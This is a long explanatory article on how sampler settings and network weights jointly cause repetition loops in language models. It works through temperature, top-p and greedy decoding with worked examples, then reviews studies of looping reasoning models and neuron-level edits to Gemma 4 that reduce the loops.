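# How decoding and sampling shape what a language model does

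## How a network and a sampler together produce text

A large language model writes text one token at a time; a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For each choice, the network, which is the trained weights and the computation that runs on them, takes in the text so far and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary. The sampler then uses those scores to choose one token, a step computer scientists usually call decoding. The sampler is ordinary code with a handful of settings, which whoever runs the model can change without changing the weights.

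In everyday use, "the model" means the network and the sampler together, which is fine for most purposes. Explaining what caused a particular output, however, requires distinguishing between them. For example, if a model repeats a sentence until it reaches a length limit, the cause could be the network, the sampler, or the way they interact.

Developers have seen models repeat themselves often enough to warn about it in their documentation. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Alibaba tells users to avoid greedy decoding in this mode, because always taking the most probable token can lead to "endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving temperature, another sampler setting, at its default of 1.0, since lower values may cause looping. Both companies attribute the problem to the settings. But a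 Qwen3 user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported, in a thread titled *repetition*, that phrases kept coming back under many sampler settings, including the recommended ones, so it looked like "a model problem".

All three could be right. Greedy decoding produces a loop only if the network keeps ranking the repeated tokens first. Even then, a sampler that sometimes picks other tokens may break the loop. Explaining this further requires looking at how a single step works.

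### One step, in order

Each step begins with the text so far: the user's prompt, any hidden instructions, and every token the model has already written. The network condenses all this into a vector $h$, a list of some thousands of numbers. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own learned vector $w_i$ of the same length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, write the token's score as

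$$z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is a learned constant. These raw scores are the logits. There is one for every token in the vocabulary, which usually means tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Up to this point nothing random has happened: the same text, weights and numerical conditions give the same logits.

The sampler may begin by editing the logits. It can forbid a token outright, add a bonus to one, or apply a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already present in the text less likely. Next it divides every logit by the temperature $T$ and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

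$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With unmodified logits and $T = 1$, this formula yields the next-token distribution, which depends on the network and the text alone.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them.

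| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.) Only differences between logits matter, because the ratio of two probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. A is 2.7 times as probable as B at temperature 1 and 7.4 times at 0.5. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or reduces a token's probability to zero.

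As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, returns the top-scoring token whenever the temperature is below 0.00001. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example it picks A every time.

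Truncation comes next and, unlike temperature, removes tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and temperature 1, A and B together reach 0.91, so the sampler drops C and rescales A and B to 0.73 and 0.27.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses a rough calculation to show why samplers discard unlikely tokens. If the implausible tokens at the bottom of the ranking together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the network then has to continue from it. Top-p also adapts to the context, which top-k can't do. After "The capital of France is", the probability sits on very few tokens, so a fixed $k$ lets implausible ones through. After "The story begins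 with", the same $k$ may cut off good continuations.

To draw a token, the program divides the interval from 0 to 1 between A, which gets 0 to 0.73, and B, which gets the rest. It then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose part of the interval contains it, so 0.60 gives A and 0.80 gives B. The seed is the number that fixes the sequence of these draws. Greedy decoding skips the draw. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text and begins the next step.

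### The order varies between programs

vLLM's documentation gives the sequence just described (penalties, temperature, truncation, draw), but other programs use different orders. Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, the server that comes with the open-source program llama.cpp, lists a default order with penalties first, truncation next and temperature last. Another program's documentation page, *Sampling parameters*, puts temperature first and penalties last. Aboulalaâ says that the order of temperature and truncation is a convention and that it matters.

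In the three-token example, suppose the temperature is 2, top-p is 0.9 and every other filter is off. With the same network and settings, the order of the steps determines whether C can appear. Under vLLM's order, temperature flattens the distribution to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 before truncation. A and B then total only about 0.81, so C remains and is drawn nearly one time in five. Under llama.cpp's order, truncation comes first and removes C from the original distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature then changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.62 and 0.38.

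A repetition penalty can't break a loop if truncation has already removed every token except the repeated one. Suppose that deep inside a repeated sentence the network gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.95. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps only that token, so a penalty applied afterwards can't change the choice. If the same penalty is applied first, it can lower the token's probability enough for others to survive truncation. A bug report that lists "top-p 0.9 and a repetition penalty" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives their order.

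According to vLLM's documentation, the program applies penalties before it makes the greedy choice, so a run at temperature 0 with a penalty switched on returns the token with the highest score after the penalty, which may not be the network's top token. The log-probabilities that vLLM reports come by default from the unmodified logits, so they differ from the probabilities the sampler used whenever a penalty, a temperature other than 1 or a truncation rule was active.

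Users of commercial services often can't change the sampler settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, and returns an error if a request sets a frequency or presence penalty. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. An outsider who sees one of these models loop can't change the sampler to see whether the looping stops.

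### The chosen token becomes input

The sampler's choice at one step can affect every later step, because the network takes each chosen token as part of its input at the next step. If two runs choose different tokens at position 5, the network receives different inputs at position 6, and from there on the runs may have different next-token distributions at every position, even though the weights are the same. This makes the sampler's influence harder to bound than it would be if the steps were independent.

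Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with an invented customer-service agent, a program in which a language model's output triggers actions. A customer asks about a refund, and the network scores four possible next moves, which they treat as single tokens to simplify the arithmetic. Looking up the order gets a logit of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. With greedy decoding, the agent looks up the order every time. With sampling at temperature 1, it does so in about 64% of runs and escalates in about 20%; at temperature 0.5, it escalates in about 9%. A single draw that escalates the case changes the reply the agent receives from the outside world, and everything the network computes afterwards depends on that reply.

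The same feedback can keep the text repeating. Aboulalaâ attributes greedy decoding's repetitions to it, because choosing a high-probability token shifts the context in a way that reinforces the same choice. In this account, the network has to respond to a repeated phrase by making it even more likely, and the sampler has to take the top token every time.

Very small disturbances can grow in the same way. Services process many users' requests together in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal relay an argument from Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the logits can change which one ranks first, and the texts then differ from that token on. This is one reason a service can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and nothing is drawn at random.

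### How an answer ends

The vocabulary contains a special end token, which the network scores like any other token. When the sampler picks it, the program stops generating text. Operators usually also set a length limit, though llama-server has none by default. llama-server also has an option that lowers the end token's logit to minus infinity, so the model can never end the text by itself.

The sampler selects the end token like any other token, so it affects whether an answer ends at all. Suppose that inside a loop the repeated token has a probability of 0.95 at every step and the end token 0.02. Sampling from the unmodified distribution would produce the end token after 50 steps on average. Greedy decoding never picks it, and neither does top-p at 0.9, since the repeated token alone exceeds the threshold. A network that is certain to stop eventually under unmodified sampling can therefore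 run forever under either setting.

Some systems then add a selection stage. In best-of-n, the system generates $n$ complete answers, a scorer (a second model or a fixed rule) ranks them, and the user sees only the top-ranked one. The generation procedure is everything besides the network that shapes the delivered text: the sampler, the stopping rules and any such selection.

### What an explanation may be about

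The question "Why did the model do that?" can be about any of three different things, and much confusion comes from answering about the wrong one.

The network's weights and the text it is given determine a single next-token distribution, including, for example, the probability of 0.67 on A. The sampler plays no part in this calculation, although it may have been used to choose some of the tokens in the text.

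Another is the distribution over whole answers, which determines how often the system refuses, loops or gets a sum right across many runs of the same prompt. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, after the sampler has modified them. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, use a toy example to show that a sampler can delete unlikely answers and also change the relative probabilities of those it keeps. In the example, the text so far is "The cat sat on", and the sampler keeps the two most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The network gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and "the" 0.3, and the complete continuation "a fence" gets 0.01. After truncation and rescaling, "a" has 0.25 and "fence" then has 0.5, so "a fence" has 0.125. The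 most likely continuation through "the" rises only from 0.18 to about 0.56, so it goes from 18 times as probable as "a fence" to 4.5 times.

The rescaling causes this. After "a", the network spread its probability over many tokens, so the two tokens the sampler kept held only 0.2 together, and the sampler multiplied both by five. After "the", the tokens it kept held 0.8, so it multiplied them by only 1.25. In their experiments, Kempton and Burrell found that this distortion was large for top-k and temperature and much smaller for top-p.

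Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but this doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. X has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer starting with X has a probability of 0.06. Y has one continuation with probability 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with X and therefore produces an answer one sixth as probable as the most probable one.

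The remaining object is one observed answer, such as the transcript in a bug report. It depends on the network, the settings and the particular draws. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the answer is a sample from a distribution before anyone fixes the seed, and is fully determined once the seed, weights, input, settings and numerical conditions are all fixed. Someone explaining a single transcript must either include the draws or settle for saying how often answers of that kind occur.

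A single next-token distribution therefore isn't enough to explain an observed answer, as the loop from the beginning of this section shows. Suppose that, once a sentence of 20 tokens has appeared twice, the network gives each next repeated token a probability of 0.95. Under plain sampling at temperature 1, the chance of copying the full sentence once more is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and the chance of twenty further copies in a row is $0.95^{400}$, or about one in 800 million. Under greedy decoding, both chances are 100%, and top-p at 0.9 gives the same result because it removes every alternative token. With these numbers, the network makes repetition likely, but the sampler determines whether it soon stops or continues indefinitely.

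If the probability is raised to 0.9999, plain sampling produces the twenty extra copies 96% of the time. The loop then continues mostly because of the probabilities the network assigns, and switching from greedy decoding (temperature 0) to plain sampling (temperature 1) would do little to stop it. Neither probability explains how the sentence came to appear twice in the first place. That depends on earlier steps, where the probabilities may have been far more even, leaving the sampler more likely options to choose from.

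## Reasoning models that loop under greedy decoding

Language models looped under greedy decoding before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the openings of 5,000 web documents and had it generate up to 200 tokens after each. Under greedy decoding, 74% of the texts ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Under plain sampling, only 0.2% did, about the same as in text written by people. Both runs used the same weights, so the difference came entirely from the sampler.

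Decoding methods that search for the most probable text, such as greedy decoding, tend to produce repetition because GPT-2 assigns repetitive text a higher probability than natural text. Holtzman and colleagues tested whether a more thorough search would find text that was both more probable and less repetitive. They used beam search, which carries several partial texts forward and keeps the most probable ones. With 16 candidates, 29% of the texts still ended in repetition. GPT-2 also gave human text a much lower average probability per token than it gave beam search's output.

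Plain sampling avoided loops but drifted into nonsense, such as a migration of something called "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to avoid both problems, and at $p = 0.95$ it repeated itself in 0.4% of texts.

### Decoders that never stop

A loop does the most damage when the text never ends. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that decoding can run forever even when text sampled from the network's full distribution always ends. This generalizes the earlier end-token example. Suppose the end token's probability never falls below some small positive number $\xi$. Under plain sampling, the chance that the text is still going after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero. Now suppose the network also ranks the end token last at every step. Any decoding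 method that always drops at least the lowest-ranked token will never pick it, so the text never ends. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p can all fail in this way.

A toy network shows how much sampling and greedy decoding can differ. At every step, it gives "continue" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" 0.4. Sampling at temperature 1 runs past 20 tokens with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about 4 times in 100,000. Greedy decoding never stops, because it always picks "continue". The chance of passing 20 tokens is about 6 in 10,000 at temperature 0.5 and 71% at 0.1.

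The outcome depends as much on the network as on the decoding method. If the probabilities were 0.49 for continuing and 0.51 for stopping instead, stopping would rank first, so greedy decoding would stop at the first step and produce an empty text rather than an endless one. The same small change would make the texts from plain sampling only somewhat shorter.

Welleck and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained networks. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, and 38% of its greedy continuations had not ended by 500 tokens. When they changed the network so that the end token's probability rose at every step, all the continuations ended within that limit, but the network became worse at predicting text. For top-k and top-p sampling, they proposed always keeping the end token among the candidates. This guarantees an ending, but the text can still repeat itself until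 the end token is sampled.

### Loops in nine reasoning models

Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but they came back with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often nine open models looped on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. For each problem and model, they generated 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. They used no repetition penalty, kept each model's default top-k and top-p, and allowed 30,000 tokens per response.

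Every model looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At temperature 0 the rates were as follows.

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
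| QwQ-32B (teacher of both OpenThinker3 models) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Numbers ending in B are parameter counts in billions. Distillation means training a student model on text from a teacher model. The OpenThinker3 students learned from their teacher's reasoning but looped far more than the teacher did.

The exact percentages depend on the threshold. If ten occurrences of a ten-token passage count as looping, the rate for QwQ-32B rises from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only this looser rule caught and found that nearly all contained harmless repetition, such as a long formula that the model had to write several times. Stricter rules lowered the rates but did not change the ordering within each family. The 20 responses at temperature 0 differ only because of small numerical disturbances, so they carry much less information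 than 20 independent draws would.

Pipis and colleagues sorted the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the hardest third with the easiest third under greedy decoding. Except for the Phi-4 models, the models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then kept repeating lines announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". They looped more on easy problems because they reached that point more often. Their loops probably have a different cause from the other models' loops.

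### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms, both of which begin with errors in what the network has learned. In the one they call risk aversion, the network can either make progress, such as by writing the next line of a proof, or take an easy step that leads back, such as restating the problem. The teacher usually makes progress. But a student that hasn't learned which of several plausible next steps is right spreads its probability over all of them, while the probability of the easy step is not split.

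Their Proposition 3.1 puts numbers on this. Suppose there are $n = 5$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. In the training text, the correct action follows with probability 0.7 and an easy action, the same in all five situations, with probability $p = 0.3$. A learner that can't tell the situations apart must use one set of probabilities everywhere: $q_0$ for the easy action and $q_1$ to $q_5$ for the others. Training minimises the average loss

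$$-0.3\log q_0 - \frac{0.7}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log q_i,$$

with the probabilities adding up to 1. The minimum gives each action a probability equal to its weight in the formula. The easy action therefore gets 0.3, and the five correct actions share the remaining 0.7, which is 0.14 each. Greedy decoding takes the easy action. If that action leads back to the same situation, greedy decoding takes it again, and so on without end.

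A learner that could tell the situations apart would give the correct action a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would choose it every time. The poor learner correctly gives the easy action 0.3, its frequency in the training text, but loops because it splits the other 0.7 among alternatives it can't tell apart. If the easy action has probability $p$ and the rest is split evenly among $n$ alternatives, the easy action ranks first whenever $p > (1-p)/n$. When $p = 0.3$, three alternatives are enough. Sampling at temperature 1 would leave the circle 70% of the time, though it would then pick a wrong action four times as often as the right one.

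To see whether a real network behaves like this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small one from scratch on a path-finding puzzle. A start point leads to a hub with five outward paths, only one of which ends at the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise jumped back to the start. The hard part is choosing the right path at the hub. Under greedy decoding, many of the network's walks went back and forth between the start and the hub until they ran out of tokens. Only 5% reached the goal, compared with 20% expected from guessing a path. With shorter paths, the network learned to pick the right one, and greedy decoding produced no loops.

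There is less evidence from a full-sized model. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about sorting twelve letters into two-letter words, endlessly restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters. Pipis and colleagues cut its text just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, while none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to judge whether each contained an idea that would advance the solution. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations did, compared with 1 of the student's.

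This fits the proposal, because the student gives progress much less probability than the teacher does. The proposition also requires the missing probability to be spread over steps that the student confuses with the right one. Pipis and colleagues didn't establish that, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified all the possible steps or their probabilities.

### When the same mistake keeps returning

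Another greedy response from OpenThinker3-1.5B failed differently. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even positions to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which isn't available. The model called this a contradiction, restarted the derivation and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle about five more times.

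Unlike the model in the letter problem, this one moves forward, but it keeps choosing the same wrong turn. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to temporally correlated errors, meaning that if the network slightly favours one option at a decision point, it tends to favour the same option at similar points later.

They reproduced the pattern in a version of their puzzle without the hard choice. Each training walk now followed a randomly chosen one of the five paths to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but its top-ranked path was the same on consecutive visits to the hub 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept re-entering the same dead ends, and only 44% of the walks reached the goal, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures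 they tested.

The second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same 60% of the time, so at least part of the persistence did not depend on the network becoming more likely to take a path after taking it once.

In this version of the puzzle, greedy decoding is more responsible for the looping than the phrase "errors in learning" implies. A perfect learner would give the five paths equal probabilities, and a program that always breaks ties the same way would still enter the same path forever. The network's errors determine which path that is. A different network can nevertheless avoid the problem. When Pipis and colleagues made the training walks slightly less likely to re-enter a path already tried, the new network never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

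### Repetition raises the probability of more repetition

A loop usually gets harder to leave once it has begun. In both of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses, the probability of the top-ranked token climbed towards 1 after the final loop began. Holtzman and colleagues had already reported that in GPT-2, each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more likely. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

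Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took sentences from Wikipedia and books, along with strings of random tokens, repeated each one up to 100 times, and fed the result to a network with 750 million parameters. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with more repetitions, then levelled off. The researchers supplied all the text themselves and only read off the probabilities, so the effect comes from the network and not from a sampler.

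Greedy decoding worsens the effect indirectly, because it writes high-probability sentences. Xu and colleagues found that repetition increases the probability of such sentences more, and faster, than that of less probable ones. At each later step, greedy decoding then picks the token that this repetition has made most probable. Plain sampling writes less probable sentences and can leave the loop at any token.

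The effect also appears in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar test on models that can listen and talk at the same time. When researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation where it hadn't occurred, the models started saying it themselves, and more insertions led to more repeats.

A network might learn to keep looping from repetition in its training data. In the version of their puzzle with the hard choice, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that did nothing but loop. The resulting network's probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, it stayed roughly level or drifted down. A few pages of repeated text in a large model's training data could have the same effect, although nobody has shown that this is why large models loop. By contrast,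 Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their network to lower the probability of each further repetition, and it then looped much less without becoming worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Does greedy decoding cause the loops?

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, describe a system that explains the code of financial software and that got stuck in loops in 75–80% of their test runs. They name greedy decoding's inability to escape loops as the root cause, but they report two general remedies. One is a form of beam search, which changes the sampler. The other is further training on pairs of repetitive and normal answers, which changes the network and which they describe as "addressing repetition at its fundamental level". If either change alone is enough to stop the loops, then success with a new sampler doesn't rule out the network as a cause, or vice versa.

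Comparing teacher and student is a better test, because it holds the sampler fixed. The teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4% of its greedy responses, and the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, in 30%. If greedy decoding were enough to cause loops, the two would loop about equally often. A student that had copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop exactly as often, so the extra 26 percentage points must come from differences between the two networks. The comparison doesn't show whether the student looped more because it was too small, with about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, or because it learned imperfectly from what it was shown. It could be both.

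QwQ-32B's low looping rate also depends on the text it is continuing. In the divisibility problem, Pipis and colleagues cut the student's response at two places and had QwQ-32B, the teacher, continue from each with greedy decoding. From the first contradiction, the teacher identified the error and reached the correct answer in all five attempts. The second cut came after the student had repeated the same mistake several times and begun repeating a single line of arithmetic. From there, all five of the teacher's continuations got stuck in the same loop. The teacher's weights and the sampler were the same in both trials, so the difference came from the preceding text, which means that earlier steps are partly responsible for a long loop.

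Raising the temperature, however, removes most loops without changing the weights, so a low temperature is close to a necessary condition for looping in these networks. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors behind the loops remain and that randomness only helps the model get past them.

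The puzzle, where the right answer is known, supports this reading. In a version of the hard puzzle whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 needed 67 tokens on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72% of the time. In the puzzle without a hard choice, where the network's errors were small, its walks at temperature 1 were as short as they should be. Raising the temperature therefore fixes the problem fully when the network is nearly right, but only partly when it is badly wrong.

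The argument from length is weaker for the large models. A small model may write long responses for many reasons, such as checking its work more often or making more mistakes, and some of these may have nothing to do with loops.

The puzzle's simplicity also limits what it can show about real reasoning. Each move is one token, so Pipis and colleagues can list every option and its probability. A step in a real proof is a stretch of text that can be worded in countless ways, and deciding which versions count as the same step requires judgement. Several causes may also act at once in a real response, whereas the puzzle was built to separate them. The evidence connecting the puzzle to real responses comes largely from two responses by one small model, and GPT-5 judged many of the continuations. Pipis and colleagues also had to retrain their puzzle networks after a reader found a mistake in how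 the training code handled padding, the filler that brings examples to equal length. Some details changed, but they report that the main conclusions held. The mistake didn't affect the loop rates of the nine reasoning models.

### What vendors advise

Companies that release reasoning models generally advise against low temperatures. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), they usually recommend values between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. Google recommends 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. This is consistent with the higher loop rates that Pipis and colleagues found on hard problems. Google repeats the warning in its prompting guide for cloud customers. Some developers set a low temperature on Gemini 2.5, often to get the same output every time,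 and Google advises them to delete that setting when they move to Gemini 3.

On some newer Gemini models, the advice no longer has any practical use. Users in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, reported that the documentation for Gemini 3.5 Flash discouraged changing temperature and top-p but that the API still accepted changes. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature. So does 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to a blog post by the developer Schmalbach that cites Google's migration guide. Developers therefore can't trigger looping on those two models by lowering the temperature.

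Google's warning gives no loop rates, so it is weak evidence about the cause. Google explains the looping by saying that Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". If Google tuned the model for temperature 1.0, it loops at 0.2 because it wasn't tuned for that temperature, and a model tuned for 0.2 might not loop there.

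## Gemma 4 loops reduced by editing the network

QwQ-32B and its student were compared using the same sampler, but the two networks differed in size, training and almost every weight. Changing only a few weights in one network is a more controlled test. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at EdgeRunner AI did this with four models from Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. They wanted an alternative to repetition penalties, which also damaged unrelated output in their tests.

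Gemma 4 models loop on long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations in alphabetical order, the smallest model, E2B, wrote 47 mostly correct entries and then repeated "Volans" for the remaining 41. Entry 47 was Virgo, number 86 in the real list, so the model had skipped about 40 names and had only two left for 41 places. E2B looped on this prompt in 7 of 8 runs with thinking mode off. The largest model, 31B, looped in 5 of 8 runs when asked for every episode of *The Wire* with thinking on, but in none with thinking off.

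These loops occurred at temperature 0.7, with top-p at 0.95, top-k at 64 and no repetition penalty, so they aren't confined to greedy decoding. In one E2B loop that repeated the constellation Scorpius, the next repeated token had a probability of 0.99997, so top-p excluded every other token. Randomness had more influence earlier in the text, since one of the eight seeds avoided the Volans-type collapse.

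Lazaridis and colleagues counted a loop when a response ended with a passage of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, or when it contained at least four consecutive list entries with the same content. They checked their automatic detector against human judgements of 81 outputs. People agreed with 88% of the loops it flagged, and it flagged 82% of the loops they found.

### From a looping response to a weight edit

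Each layer of Gemma 4 adds to a running vector for every token position. After the last layer, this vector becomes the $h$ that determines the logits. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part made of neurons. Each neuron uses the running vector to compute a number called its activation, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the running vector.

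Lazaridis and colleagues recorded a looping response and removed the attention or neuron part of one layer at a time, a procedure called ablation. They measured how much each removal changed the probability of the loop's next token, $t$. This gave them a shortlist of layers, in which they scored every neuron $n$ by

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log P(t)}{\partial a_n(p)},$$

where $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$. The score estimates how much $\log P(t)$ would change if the neuron contributed nothing. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at a single position, and the gradient there is 0.1. Its score is −0.2, so silencing it would multiply the token's probability by about $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. Neurons with negative scores support the loop, and those with positive scores oppose it.

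The researchers used the scores only to select candidate neurons. To test a candidate, they multiplied its output vector by a constant. Zero silences the neuron, a number above 1 strengthens it, and a negative number reverses its effect. They then generated complete responses of up to 1,536 tokens to eight list prompts, with eight seeds and thinking on or off, and counted the loops.

The 26B model needed a different method because it does most of the corresponding computation in "experts", which are blocks of neurons. A router selects a few experts for each token. Lazaridis and colleagues looked for experts that the router selected much more often during a loop than before it. They found three that it selected for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% during it, and switched those three off.

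They chose the edits using these development prompts, then tested them unchanged on new seeds and six other prompts. The table gives the number of loops before and after each edit.

| Model | Selected edit | Development loops, of 128 | Held-out loops, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 strengthened | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons silenced | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons silenced | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
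| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

Across the four models, the number of held-out responses that looped fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. The edits were small relative to the networks. E4B has 430,080 neurons of the kind edited, and the 1,062 edited in 31B are 0.08% of its total.

Reversing one neuron in layer 10 removed all 13 of E2B's development loops, which is the result in the paper's title, but it also lowered the score on one benchmark by 2.6 percentage points. A weaker reversal, combined with strengthening a neuron in layer 12, also removed all the loops and reduced the largest benchmark drop to 0.7 points, so the researchers selected the two-neuron version.

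### How far the result generalises

The one-neuron edit did much worse on the held-out prompts, where loops fell only from 6 to 4 of 96. It removed five loops and caused three new ones, so an edit can change which responses loop without making loops much rarer.

Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of development prompts. The other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model looped on either before or after editing, so all of the improvement came from the four reworded prompts. After accounting for the small number of prompts, Lazaridis and colleagues estimated an overall reduction of 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each individual model included zero.

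To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, the researchers also made five random edits to each model, using the same layers, operations and number of neurons or experts. With thinking on, the original 31B looped in 27% of held-out responses, the randomly edited versions in 17.5% on average, and the version with the selected edit in 6%. Random edits therefore removed about a third of the loops, but the selected edit beat all five. The selected edits also beat every random edit for E4B, and for E2B with thinking off. For 26B, random edits did about as well as the selected one, so there is little reason to think that the three selected experts have a special role in looping.

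The neuron scores were unstable from loop to loop. Lazaridis and colleagues recorded six loops from each of E4B and 31B and ranked the neurons separately for each loop. For loops from the same prompt, the average correlation between rankings was 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The top-100 lists overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. Because a neuron's rank in one loop is a poor guide to its rank in the next, the evidence for the edits comes from the loop counts and the comparison with random edits.

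This instability is less surprising if identical loops can have different internal causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) used greedy decoding to produce the same looping text from two kinds of prompt in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Some prompts were natural text that happened to lead into a loop, while others already contained the repeated passage twice. The token probabilities differed between the two, especially in the early repetitions. One attention head, a component of a layer's attention mechanism, contributed towards continuing the loop after natural prompts and against it after the constructed ones. Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution to the next token without switching the heads off, so this evidence is correlational.

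### Explaining a token and changing a whole response

In E2B, the layers that produced the loop token were not the best ones to edit. Removing the neuron part of layer 13 from the recorded Scorpius loop reduced the token's probability from 0.99997 to 0.017, and removing the attention part of layer 14 or the neuron part of layer 15 brought it close to zero. But silencing loop-supporting neurons in layer 15 made the looping worse, because the model started repeating a different constellation.

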